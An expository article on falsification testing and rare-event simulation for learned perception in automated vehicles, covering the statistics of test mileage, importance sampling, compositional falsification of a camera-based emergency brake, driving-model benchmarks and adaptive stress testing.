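# Falsification testing and rare-event simulation for learned perception

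## Why average accuracy and test mileage leave rare failures unmeasured

Falsification testing and rare-event simulation are two ways of studying rare failures in automated systems. Falsification means searching for any situation in which the system breaks a stated safety requirement. Rare-event simulation uses statistical techniques to estimate how often failures would occur in real use, without waiting for them to happen by chance. Engineers now apply both to cars, aircraft and other machines that rely on learned perception. Learned perception is software, usually a neural network trained on examples, that turns sensor data into detected objects, positions and predicted movements. The sensors are typically cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

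Engineers can't check a learned perception system just by reading it, because no programmer wrote the rule by which it recognises a pedestrian. Any such rule is contained in the millions of numerical weights that training adjusted. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, note that engineers can prove properties of small networks by analysing their weights, but generally can't do so for large ones. Testers therefore treat the network as a black box, supplying inputs and observing outputs. This gives them statistical evidence, and its value depends heavily on which statistic they choose.

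Developers usually measure a detector's accuracy on a test set, a collection of labelled recordings held back from training. Suppose a detector finds the pedestrian in 99.9% of 10,000 such recordings, missing ten. Suppose it also always fails in one scenario, a fully specified situation that includes the road, the weather, the other road users and their behaviour. For example, a person might be pushing a bicycle across a wet road with the low sun behind them. If that scenario appears in one in a million recordings, the chance that the test set contains even one example is about 1%. Even if it did contain one, accuracy would drop only from 99.90% to 99.89%, a change too small to notice.

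An accuracy of 99.9% also doesn't convert into a crash rate. Many misses are harmless because the network detects the pedestrian in the next image, a twentieth of a second later. Others persist for two seconds and end in a collision. Accuracy on separate images counts every missed detection the same, and the recorded images don't change in response to the network's output. Only a closed-loop test, in which the system's actions change what its sensors receive next, shows whether a late detection leads to late braking and a collision.

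Driving the whole car and counting crashes avoids that particular problem. It runs into others.

### Four objections to testing

Reliability engineers worked through most of the difficulty in the early 1990s, when the worry was flight-control computers. The sample-size objection is the simplest: showing directly that a failure is very rare takes more trials than anyone can run. The arithmetic is short. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. By convention a tester rules out any value of p that would have made such a clean run less than 5% likely. The borderline case is

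(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so the bound is p ≈ 3/n. After 10,000 clean scenarios, the true failure probability could still be as high as 0.0003, which is 300 times one in a million. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million clean scenarios.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to autonomous vehicles. They used the equivalent formula n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R), where C is the confidence wanted and R the chance of getting through one mile without a failure. American roads saw 32,719 deaths in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. Three divided by 0.0000000109 is about 275 million, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a single death before its makers could claim, with 95% confidence, a death rate no worse than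 the human one. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. (Waymo's robotaxis have since covered roughly that distance without a driver, though in public service and not before it.)

A test with no deaths requires the fewest miles. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and stronger claims would require far more.

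| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, no failures seen | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate shown to be 20% better than the human rate, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

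Ordinary crashes, in the right-hand columns, are common enough for a test fleet to measure. Test mileage becomes inadequate only as the event gets rarer. The human benchmark has changed little. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American death rate at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, which would make the clean-run requirement between 214 and 272 million miles.

Aviation sets a much harder target. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Such a system runs for ten billion hours between failures on average, so a single copy on test would take about 1.14 million years to produce one failure, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years. Budgets, they noted, rarely stretch to more than ten. (At 25 miles an hour, the human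 death rate on the road comes to about 2.7 per ten million hours, so the aircraft target is some 2,700 times stricter.)

Butler and Finelli also considered ways around this problem. One approach is to fix bugs and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after programmers removed one bug to 0.00077 after they removed the sixth. Extending that trend, Butler and Finelli estimated that the program would meet the target after 23 bugs were removed, and that the 23rd would take an expected 340,000 years to appear. Another approach is redundancy. If three separately written programs are each wrong once in a million inputs and their errors are independent, a majority vote among them would be wrong about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, coincident errors were far more common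 than they would be if errors were independent. A car maker that relies on camera and lidar to compensate for each other's errors needs the same kind of independence, but heavy rain can impair both sensors at once.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached much the same conclusion using Bayesian statistics, in which an observer revises a prior belief as evidence comes in. For an observer with no prior view, t hours of failure-free running give even odds that the next t hours will also pass without a failure. Even odds of surviving another billion hours therefore require a billion failure-free hours first. A strong prior belief shortens the wait, but the conclusion then depends almost entirely on that belief. Littlewood and Strigini found that an observer who claims a median of a million hours to the next failure after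 testing for only a thousand more or less has to believe in the million hours at the outset.

People still argue about this. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a system-safety mailing list, Jones (2025) complained that RAND had put numbers into a basic formula on simplistic assumptions. Strigini (2025) answered that RAND's conclusion is right if accident-free distance is the only evidence and neither the car nor the way people use it changes. That seems a fair reading. The calculation leaves room for other evidence, and the conclusion then depends on how good that evidence is.

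Computing is cheap enough for a simulator to run through millions of miles overnight. Looking back after twenty years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that simulated testing had loosened the sample-size limit. They added that other doubts then become the main concern, such as whether the test equipment and the program that judges each result can be trusted. They also rejected the fixed numerical limit that later writers had attributed to them. How much anyone can claim depends on the system and the evidence available for it.

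Simulating the trials makes the representativeness objection pressing. Test results hold only for the distribution tested, which may differ from the base distribution, the assumed probability of each scenario in real use. Software engineers call this the operational profile. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a program can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to the next. A detector's excellent record in dry, bright suburbs therefore doesn't show how well it works on winter nights. Simulation adds a second problem, since rendered images differ from real ones. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, found no rigorous method for turning a simulator's degree of realism into a statement about risk.

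The residual-risk objection is that the failures a search finds do not show how much risk remains in those it misses. Littlewood and Strigini explain that reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In their data from a command-and-control system, the mean time to failure was 289 units after 6,380 units of running time and 1,054 after 74,364, so nearly twelve times the testing produced less than a fourfold improvement.

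Littlewood and Strigini report that about a third of the faults in large IBM systems each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Zhao and colleagues, citing the same IBM study, put the share at over 60%. With either figure, the number of bugs repaired is a poor guide to safety, because finding many 5,000-year bugs may remove less risk than finding a few common ones through random testing. Covering every category of scenario on a checklist is also a poor guide, because, as Zhao and colleagues observe, coverage measures which inputs the testers have exercised and does not translate into a probability of a crash.

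The changed-system objection is that evidence gathered on one software version may not hold for the next. Most models of find-and-fix testing assume that repairs succeed. Littlewood and Strigini objected that a repair can introduce a new fault, that there is no limit to how bad that fault might be, and that the only way to regain confidence seems to be another long run without failures. They reported that the reliability of some large systems eventually levels off because the next fix is as likely to do harm as good. Learned perception makes this worse. Developers usually fix a missed pedestrian by retraining the network with more examples, which can shift weights that also affect its response to cyclists, lorries and shadows. If every monthly release reset the count, Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars would log about 1.8 million miles on each version, less than 1% of the 275 million needed.

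### Three tasks

All these tests rely on failures occurring by chance. The alternative is to search for them, and Corso and colleagues formally define three things a tester might look for. Let x stand for a scenario and p(x) for its probability under the base distribution. A simulation turns x into a record of what happened, and that record either meets the safety requirement or breaks it.

- Falsification: find any x that breaks the requirement.
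- Most-likely failure search: among all the x that break it, find the one with the largest p(x).
- Failure probability estimation: add up p(x) over every x that breaks it. The total is the failure probability, the chance that a scenario drawn from the base distribution ends in failure.

For an automatic brake that must never hit a pedestrian, falsification might find a failure involving a person in a white coat in front of a white lorry during a snowstorm. That failure is real, but perhaps no driver will ever encounter it. A search for the most likely failure would instead find a more ordinary case, such as a person in dark clothes stepping out from behind a parked van at dusk. To predict how many of next year's drives will end in a collision, the manufacturer needs an estimate of the failure probability, which neither search provides.

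All of these searches can be guided by a graded score. Most simulated drives end without a collision, and that result alone gives no hint about where to try next. Testers therefore score each drive, often by the smallest distance between the car and the other road user, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the scenario to lower the score. Corso and colleagues describe a score for finding the most likely failure. With it, the algorithm makes the scenario more dangerous until it crosses the danger threshold and counts as a failure, then tries to make it more probable.

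Falsification can refute a claim of perfect safety without a large sample, because one failing scenario is enough, however rare it is. Finding no failures proves much less, since the search may have missed them. Even a search that finds a failure can mislead. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification methods tend to converge on one failure, either the most likely or the most severe, and leave the rest of the space unexplored.

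Estimating the failure probability is more demanding than finding a failure or finding the most likely one, and it accomplishes both. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, explain that the estimate requires a collection of failures, each with its probability under the base distribution. Any of these failures falsifies the system, and the one with the highest probability is the most likely failure found.

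### The cost of plain simulation

The direct way to estimate a failure probability p is to draw N scenarios from the base distribution, simulate each one and report the fraction that fail. The expected number of failures is Np. For rare events the actual count scatters around that number by about its square root, so the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(Np). To hold the relative error to e, the tester needs

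N ≈ 1/(p e²)

runs, the figure that O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, also give. With p = 0.00001 and e = 0.1 that makes ten million runs, which would produce about a hundred failures and 9,999,900 uneventful drives. Each run may involve rendering camera images and passing them through the full driving software. The sample-size objection has followed the tester into the simulator.

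### Importance sampling and the region it can miss

Importance sampling cuts the number of uneventful drives. The tester draws scenarios from an altered distribution q, the proposal distribution, under which dangerous scenarios come up more often than in real use, and then weights each result to undo the distortion:

estimated failure probability = (1/n) × the sum, over the runs that fail, of p(x)/q(x).

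If the proposal distribution q produces a scenario a thousand times as often as the base distribution does, each failure in that scenario counts as one thousandth of a failure. The estimated failure rate is right on average as long as q gives every failing scenario some chance of occurring.

The ideal proposal distribution would draw only failing scenarios, in proportion to their base probabilities. Every run would then have the same weight, equal to the failure probability, so one run would be enough to find it. O'Kelly and colleagues note that nobody can build this distribution, because building it requires knowing the failure probability already. Practical methods start with a rough proposal distribution, see which scenarios come closest to failure, shift the distribution towards them and repeat. These methods take the base distribution as given, so better sampling does not answer the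 representativeness objection. O'Kelly and colleagues say the resulting probability is meaningful only if the tester can estimate the base distribution.

A problem that is harder to detect arises when there is more than one kind of failure. Suppose a car fails in two separate regions of the scenario space. Region A might be pedestrians at dusk, with a base probability of 0.00006, and region B stationary lorries in fog, with a base probability of 0.00004. The true failure probability is then 0.0001. An earlier search found only A, so the tester draws half of all samples from A and the other half from the base distribution.

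Of 1,000 runs, about 500 land in A and fail. The proposal distribution draws scenarios in A about 8,300 times as often as the base distribution, so each of those failures gets a weight of about 0.00012. The estimated failure probability is 500 × 0.00012 / 1,000, or 0.00006. The number of hits in A would vary by about 16 from one batch of runs to another, so the apparent error is 16/500, or about 3%. Plain simulation would need on the order of ten million runs to reach 3%.

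Yet the estimate is missing 40% of the true risk, the part in B. The tester can reach B only through the 500 or so draws that follow the base distribution, and at a probability of 0.00004 per draw, that gives an expected 0.02 runs in B per batch. In about 98 batches out of 100, no run reaches B. In the other two, a single failure in B has a weight of 2 and raises the estimate to about 0.002, twenty times the truth. The estimate is right on average only because these two cases balance out. Its relative error is about 280%, against about 320% for a thousand runs of plain simulation, so the sampling method barely reduces the error. It also makes B harder to find. By the 3/n rule, a 95% chance of seeing B at least once takes 150,000 runs with this method and only 75,000 from the base distribution.

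B is a missed failure region, a set of failing scenarios that the search never reaches, so the estimated failure probability comes out too low. The residual-risk objection therefore also applies to the method that was supposed to supply the number. A missed region is dangerous because the usual warning sign is absent, since the tester computes the 3% from the runs that took place and none of them was in B.

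Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, proved that this can happen even in a simple case with a single normally distributed quantity. The system fails when the quantity is above γ or below −kγ, but the proposal distribution is centred on γ alone. As γ grows, the true relative error grows exponentially. The estimate approaches the probability of the upper extreme only, and with high probability the error computed from the samples stays modest. The lower extreme can account for most of the failure probability. With γ = 4 and k = 0.9, its share is about 83%, yet fewer than one in ten trillion draws from the proposal distribution land there.

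They recommend a mixture as the proposal distribution, with one component for each separate cluster of failures, centred on the likeliest failure in that cluster. Because testers can't be sure they have found every cluster, they also recommend seeking an upper bound on the failure probability instead of a point estimate, since safety work can tolerate an overestimate but not a hidden underestimate. Arief and colleagues train a second neural network to mark out the failing scenarios so cautiously that it never labels a true failure as safe, then measure the probability of the whole marked area.

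The guarantee rests on a geometric assumption, roughly that if a scenario causes a failure, it will still cause one when its parameters are more extreme. This is plausible for the gap to the car in front, but much less so for a camera-based neural network, which can lose a pedestrian at 40 metres after detecting the same person at 50 and then detect them again at 30. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that software in general fails because of particular, unobvious combinations of events, and seldom because of too much of any one stress.

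## An emergency brake with a camera classifier: searching for any failure

Falsification is the least demanding of the three tasks. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) applied it to an automatic emergency brake that relies partly on a camera and a neural network. To their knowledge, no one had applied it before to a complete control loop containing such a network. Their networks are long out of date, but the procedure still shows clearly how to search for failures in a system whose inputs include images.

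In the simulation, a car approaches a stationary vehicle. Radar measures the distance once it is under 30 metres. At longer distances, a camera feeds an image classifier, a network that detects whether the picture contains a vehicle, and a detection puts the brake into a warning mode. As the danger grows, the controller moves to automatic braking, then to full braking when it calculates that a crash is unavoidable. The tester can vary the starting speed (up to 40 mph), the starting distance (up to 60 metres) and the picture. The pictures are hard to search because the number of possible colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels has more than four million digits, and almost all of those images are meaningless noise.

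### Turning the requirement into a score

Dreossi and colleagues wrote the requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. It has the usual "and", "or" and "not", plus operators such as "always" and "eventually" that apply over a stated period. A typical formula is "the gap to the vehicle ahead is always at least d metres". A program can check a simulated drive against the formula and return true or false. It can also return a number, called the robustness:

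robustness = the minimum over time t of (gap(t) − d).

With d set at 5 metres, a drive whose closest approach is 7 metres has a robustness of +2, and one that comes within 4 metres has a robustness of −1. The sign shows whether the drive met the requirement, and the size shows by how much it met or missed it. For "eventually", the program takes the maximum over time, and for "and" it takes the lower of the two scores, so even a long requirement gets a single score. Falsification is the search for a drive that scores below zero.

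*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives a worked example of a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. The robustness is 120 minus the top speed in that period. If the driver starts at full throttle and later lets go, the car peaks at 119.6 within the 20 seconds and scores +0.42. If the driver stays at full throttle, the car reaches 120.2 and scores −0.21. A true-or-false check would not show that the first drive came very close to failing.

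This does not work well when the tester changes the image. If the tester darkens an image slightly, the gap stays the same until the classifier changes its answer, and then the gap may drop by tens of metres at once. An optimisation algorithm that relies on gradual improvement gets no guidance.

### Searching only where the classifier matters

Dreossi and colleagues avoided the problem by first leaving the network out. They ran the braking model over the whole range of speeds and distances with a perfect classifier, one that always recognises the vehicle. From some starting conditions the car still crashed because it was too fast and too close, so no classifier could have prevented the crash. They then ran the same model with a classifier that is always wrong. From some starting conditions the car still stopped safely, so the network's answer makes no difference there.

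That leaves the starting conditions that are safe with the perfect classifier and unsafe with the always-wrong one, which Dreossi and colleagues call the region of uncertainty. The real network's classifications can affect whether the car crashes only in this region. The brake uses the camera only beyond 30 metres, so the researchers could also ignore shorter starting distances.

Next they looked for pictures that the network gets wrong, at distances inside the region. They generated images of a car on a desert road, varying the car's left-to-right position, its distance and the brightness rather than individual pixels. They picked 1,000 combinations with a method that spreads points more evenly than random sampling, then ran AlexNet and Inception-v3, two general-purpose networks trained on a large collection of labelled photographs, on the resulting images. Interpolating between the results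 gave a rough map of where each network fails to recognise the car. On 300 further images, the map disagreed with AlexNet's output 8.7% of the time and with Inception-v3's 17.3% of the time. AlexNet tended to recognise a car in either lane but miss one in the middle of the road, perhaps because its training pictures included too few cars there.

The last step was to put the real network back and run the whole system with the suspect pictures. All six starts below involve a misread image.

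| Starting distance | Starting speed | Robustness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 m | 24 mph | 7.40 | No crash |
| 40 m | 25 mph | −24.60 | Crash |
| 45 m | 25 mph | 7.67 | No crash |
| 45 m | 27 mph | −23.86 | Crash |
| 50 m | 28 mph | 9.93 | No crash |
| 56 m | 31 mph | −24.38 | Crash |

The required gap here was zero, so the robustness is the smallest gap. A value of −24.60 means the simulated car went 24.6 metres past the point of contact. The car stopped safely from 24 mph with 35 metres to stop in, but crashed from 25 mph with 40 metres. A tester couldn't have predicted that from stopping distances, so every candidate needs its own closed-loop run.

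Dreossi and colleagues also checked that the camera image had caused the crashes. For two of them, they kept the speed and distance the same and moved the stationary vehicle sideways, to a position where AlexNet should recognise it. The robustness rose from −23.86 to 9.09 in one case and from −24.38 to 12.41 in the other.

In a second experiment, a car had to brake for cows in a simulator made by the online school Udacity. The network had reached 95% accuracy on its validation images. Dreossi and colleagues varied the cow's position, its rotation and the amount of red in the picture, and found a cluster of images that the network misclassified. The car hit the cow in most of the cases from this cluster that they tried in the simulator.

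### Misread images and crashes

A misread image need not cause a crash, even if the network misreads the next one too. Radar may take over in time, or the car may be moving slowly enough to stop anyway. Inception-v3, for example, missed the car in the picture at one isolated point surrounded by correct answers. Testers hope to find such corner cases, but this one had no effect because the picture corresponded to a distance of 4.88 metres, where the brake relies on radar.

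Crashes also happen without misread images. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) examined simulated crashes of DiffusionDrive, an end-to-end network, meaning one that turns sensor data directly into a planned path. In 95.9% of the crashes the network had detected the other vehicle and hit it all the same. (A vehicle counted as detected if the network picked it up at least half the time at distances of 5 to 35 metres. Stricter and looser thresholds gave between 89% and 98%.)

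How far do errors on images predict bad driving? In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) collected from earlier research 38 ways of altering an image, such as adding noise, blur, fog or false colours. They kept the 32 that left a valid driving scene and applied them at five strengths. They tested two networks. SegFormer, which labels every pixel as road, vehicle and so on, was tested on recorded scenes. DAVE-2, which steers and controls speed from camera images, drove ten roads in each of two simulators.

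Impulse noise, which scatters bright and dark dots over the picture, was among the worst distortions for SegFormer. It cut the overlap between SegFormer's labels and the correct ones from 0.66 to 0.41, where 1 is perfect. With the same noise, DAVE-2 still completed 96% of its drives in one simulator and 100% in the other. Artificial snow lowered SegFormer's overlap only to 0.64, but DAVE-2 completed just 30% of its drives in the first simulator. It completed 96% in the second, so the result depended as much on the simulator as on the snow.

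SegFormer and DAVE-2 are different networks doing different jobs, which makes that comparison weaker than it looks. A follow-up, *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026), avoided this problem by comparing the same software's errors on recordings with its behavior on the road. It altered live sensor data on a full-size Volkswagen Passat driving at 20 km/h along a public street. Simulated raindrops on the lens produced eight times the average steering error of a high-pass filter, which keeps only the fine detail in an image. But when each was applied at full strength, the car finished the route with the raindrops and ran into an obstacle with the filter.

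Lidar showed the same mismatch. Randomly thinning out the lidar points left the software with 74% of its usual detections, and the car completed every run. Adding noise only to the points on nearby objects left it with 94%, yet the car collided at every noise strength tested. Lambertenghi and colleagues noticed that the software briefly stopped detecting parked vehicles, and they suspect that even such short gaps can cause a collision. This suggests a weakness in the 2017 method. Its two extremes are a classifier that is always right and one that is always wrong, but a classifier that flickers between right and wrong could make a controller fail in conditions where neither extreme does.

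### When the search finds nothing

Dreossi and colleagues said that nobody can expect to prove such a system correct this way. Their image search covered 1,000 pictures of one car on one desert road. If it had found no failures, that would have shown nothing about lorries or rain, and not much about the untested pictures in between.

The 3/n rule also doesn't apply to a guided search, because it holds only for scenarios drawn at random from the base distribution. A guided search chooses each scenario based on the results of earlier ones. If it finds no failure, the tester learns only that this particular search, with this budget, found none.

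Other searches may do better. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a language model to propose inputs, and tested this method on problems from an annual competition between falsification tools. For the speed limit of 120, random sampling found no violation in ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each. A competing tool called FReaK succeeded in all ten attempts, after about five simulations on average. The language model proposed throttle and brake settings that caused a violation on the first try every time, presumably because it had learned how a throttle affects speed. But on another problem, with a neural network controller, random sampling succeeded in all ten attempts, while the language model succeeded in only one of ten, with a smaller budget of 100 simulations.

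The number of failures found depends just as much on the search. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Gu, Koufos and colleagues, 2026) tested one fixed driving program on a simulated highway with three versions of a search tool. The three versions found 12, 14 and 52 failures per 100 scenarios, although the car was equally safe in all three cases. The program was rule-based, and the tests corrupted its position and speed data instead of camera images, but failure counts for a camera-based system depend on the search in the same way.

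### Strange failures and repairs

The obvious complaint about falsification is that it finds exotic cases, such as a cow standing at an odd angle in reddish light, without showing how likely they are. The robustness score makes this worse because it measures severity but not frequency, so a bizarre scenario that scores −24 ranks above an everyday one that scores −1. Adaptive stress testing addresses this by including each scenario's probability in the search.

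Defenders have two replies. One is that even an exotic failure refutes a claim of perfect safety. Few manufacturers say that their cars never crash, but engineers do write absolute requirements, such as "the brake always stops for a stationary vehicle below 40 mph", and falsification can test those.

The other reply is that engineers can fix the failures they find. In 2025, Lambertenghi and colleagues gave DAVE-2 one extra round of training on altered images, then tested it on new roads in simulated weather that the extra training hadn't included. The share of roads it completed rose from 14% to 57% in fog, from 42% to 78% in rain, from 35% to 78% in snow and from 64% to 78% in normal conditions. So unrealistic alterations can still be useful for training, although DAVE-2's side-to-side movement within the lane roughly doubled in normal conditions.

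### Failures in current driving networks

The complaint about exotic cases is weaker because current networks also fail in less exotic ones. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) uses tests designed by hand instead of by an optimiser. It runs in CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, where earlier benchmarks had mostly tested networks on the same scenarios they were trained on. Fail2Drive consists of 100 pairs of short routes covering 17 new kinds of scenario. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, and they differ in only one thing. For example, an animal might cross the road instead of a pedestrian, or a parked car might stand at an unusual angle.

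Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned driving models three times each. The share of routes completed successfully was on average 22.8% lower in the new scenarios than in the familiar versions. SimLingo, which is built on a vision-language model, fell from 79.3% to 55.0%. A rule-based program with access to the simulator's internal data fell only from 97.0% to 95.3%, so nearly all the new scenarios were solvable.

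Some of the scenarios are exotic. In one, a wall stands across the road, usually with a life-size photograph of a road printed on it. The four best models went from near-perfect scores to zero, including TransFuser++, whose lidar should have detected a solid surface. Others are mundane. When trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road, all four models often failed to stop. In one case, TransFuser++ detected the vehicle ahead but still planned to continue at full speed. When a few pedestrians walked along the lane ahead, SimLingo collided in 87% of runs.

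PlanT 2.0 is the most revealing case because better perception would not have fixed its failure. It uses no sensors, and the simulator gives it the true position of every object. It scored 100 on a standard construction site, but when Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign in the road, its score dropped to 0. It had apparently learned to change lanes when it encountered cones rather than when something was in its way.

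The models did much better when they only had to slow down for something that looked unfamiliar. In those scenarios the four best models lost about 7% on a combined score, compared with 54% in scenarios that required unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a blocked road. Gerstenecker and colleagues don't claim that the numbers transfer to real roads. The scenarios also have no base distribution, so the 22.8% is not an estimate of risk.

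### Where the failures begin

A single failing scenario doesn't show how close the system is to failing elsewhere. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) changed one measured quantity in small steps and recorded where the behaviour changed. They call the result a failure-boundary profile. At each step they estimated how often the model attempts to get through, which they call commitment, and how often it gets through without touching anything, which they call competence. The dangerous steps are those where commitment is high and competence is low.

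In one test, two parked cars leave a gap that shrinks over 12 steps from 3.64 metres to nothing. The test car is 1.84 metres wide, and Bulat and colleagues counted any gap under 2.30 metres as blocked. A model called TFv6 usually attempted gaps of 2.82 metres or more and usually got through cleanly at 2.84 metres or more, so it stopped trying at almost exactly the width where it would have started to fail. SimLingo attempted every gap, including the fully closed one, and usually got through cleanly only above 3.38 metres.

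CARLA's standard driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and other offences. On the four blocked gaps, with three runs each, it gave these results:

| Model | Mean driving score | Stopped (of 12) | Hit the parked cars (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 52.2 | 0 | 12 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 44.0 | 3 | 6 |
| TransFuser++ | 40.6 | 12 | 0 |
| HiP-AD | 39.2 | 11 | 1 |
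| TFv6 | 39.1 | 12 | 0 |
| Rule-based expert | 37.8 | 12 | 0 |
| BridgeDrive | 36.1 | 0 | 12 |

(PlanT 2.0 squeezed through the widest of these gaps, 2.07 metres, without contact in its other three runs.)

SimLingo got the highest score by pushing through parked cars. How well a falsification search works depends on the score it minimises. A tester who searched for low driving scores would have rated TFv6's correct stop as a worse result than SimLingo's collision.

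Moving traffic was harder for all the models. Bulat and colleagues tested them on an everyday manoeuvre, turning left across a stream of oncoming cars, and counted 29 cases per model in which the car should have waited because the gaps were too short. The rule-based expert waited in 13 of them, TFv6 in 6 and BridgeDrive in 3. The other learned models never waited.

Bulat and colleagues also found problems with the testing itself. They repeated one run five times with identical settings and got two different driving scores, 53.7 and 32.2, because the simulator's physics diverged after a collision. Confirming a failure may therefore take several runs. They also criticised Fail2Drive for using the rule-based expert to check that a scenario is solvable. In one of their own tests, where a vending machine juts into the lane, the expert hit the machine in all 36 runs although there was always room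 to pass.

In their last experiment, Bulat and colleagues showed that repairing one failure can introduce another. They used a warehouse robot that had to pass through gaps between stacks of cartons, or stop if a gap was too narrow. The original network was too cautious. It passed cleanly in only 11 of the 35 runs where there was room, and stopped in all 15 where there wasn't. They then retrained the whole network on demonstrations from two other kinds of obstacle. The new version passed cleanly in all 35 runs where there was room, but drove into the stacks in all 15 where there wasn't. A tester who re-ran only the gaps that the original network had wrongly failed to pass would have seen every run succeed and missed these collisions.

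## Lidar tracking in simulated rain: searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing, the method that includes each scenario's probability in the search, began in aviation. Ritchie Lee and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test collision avoidance systems, which tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The fullest account is *Adaptive Stress Testing*, by Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018). They point out that testers can almost always cause a simulated car to crash, for instance by having an oncoming driver swerve into its lane at the last moment. Such a crash reveals little about the car, so Lee and his colleagues wanted the search to find the most likely failure.

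The review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) lists flight management systems, autonomous driving and large language models among the method's later uses. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) discusses it in connection with ships.

### Turning probability into a reward

A simulation runs in short time steps. At each step something random happens around the system, such as a gust of wind or a pilot's decision to turn. Lee and colleagues call this a disturbance, and a model built from data or expert judgement gives its probability. If each disturbance is independent of the earlier ones, the probability of a whole sequence is the product

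p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(x_T).

The aim is to find the sequence with the largest product among those that end in failure. A search program chooses the disturbances and learns from rewards, a technique called reinforcement learning. The rewards work as follows:

- For each ordinary step, the program receives log p(x), the logarithm of the disturbance's probability.
- If the run ends in failure, it receives a fixed reward, which can be zero.
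- If the run ends without a failure, it receives a penalty.

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and a larger number always has a larger logarithm. The failing sequence with the highest total reward is therefore also the one with the highest probability. Here are three made-up sequences, with a penalty of 1,000:

| Probabilities of the three disturbances | Product | Sum of logarithms | Outcome | Total reward |
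|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.729 | −0.32 | No failure | −1,000.32 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.01 | 0.0025 | −5.99 | Failure | −5.99 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.001 | −6.91 | Failure | −6.91 |

The first sequence is by far the most probable, but the penalty rules it out. Of the two failures, the search ranks the one with two ordinary moments and one rare one above the one with three moderately unlucky moments. In the aircraft tests, the penalty was the distance by which the two aircraft missed each other, so a near miss received a smaller penalty than an uneventful flight.

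### Searching a tree of disturbances

Even a short simulation has an enormous number of possible sequences. Lee and colleagues explored them with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. The tree records the sequences tried so far, and each run has four stages.

1. The program starts at the root and follows existing branches. At each point it picks the disturbance with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N / n). Q is the average reward that followed this choice in earlier runs, N is the number of visits to this point, and n is the number of times the program made this choice. The second term favours choices that it has rarely tried, and the constant c sets how strongly.
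2. Now and then it adds a new random branch. The number of branches at a point may grow only as fast as kN^α. With the aircraft settings, k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, a point has about 25 branches after 100 visits. Without a limit the program would keep trying new disturbances and never return to a promising one.
3. When it reaches a sequence that is not yet in the tree, it finishes the run with random disturbances.
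4. It adds up the rewards and updates the averages along the path.

The program also keeps a record of the best run so far, because that run often comes from the random third stage.

The program chooses a seed, the number that starts the simulator's random number generator. The simulator then draws a disturbance from its model and reports that disturbance's probability. Replaying the same seeds recreates the same run. The program can therefore test software whose internal workings are hidden, and it can only produce disturbances that the model allows.

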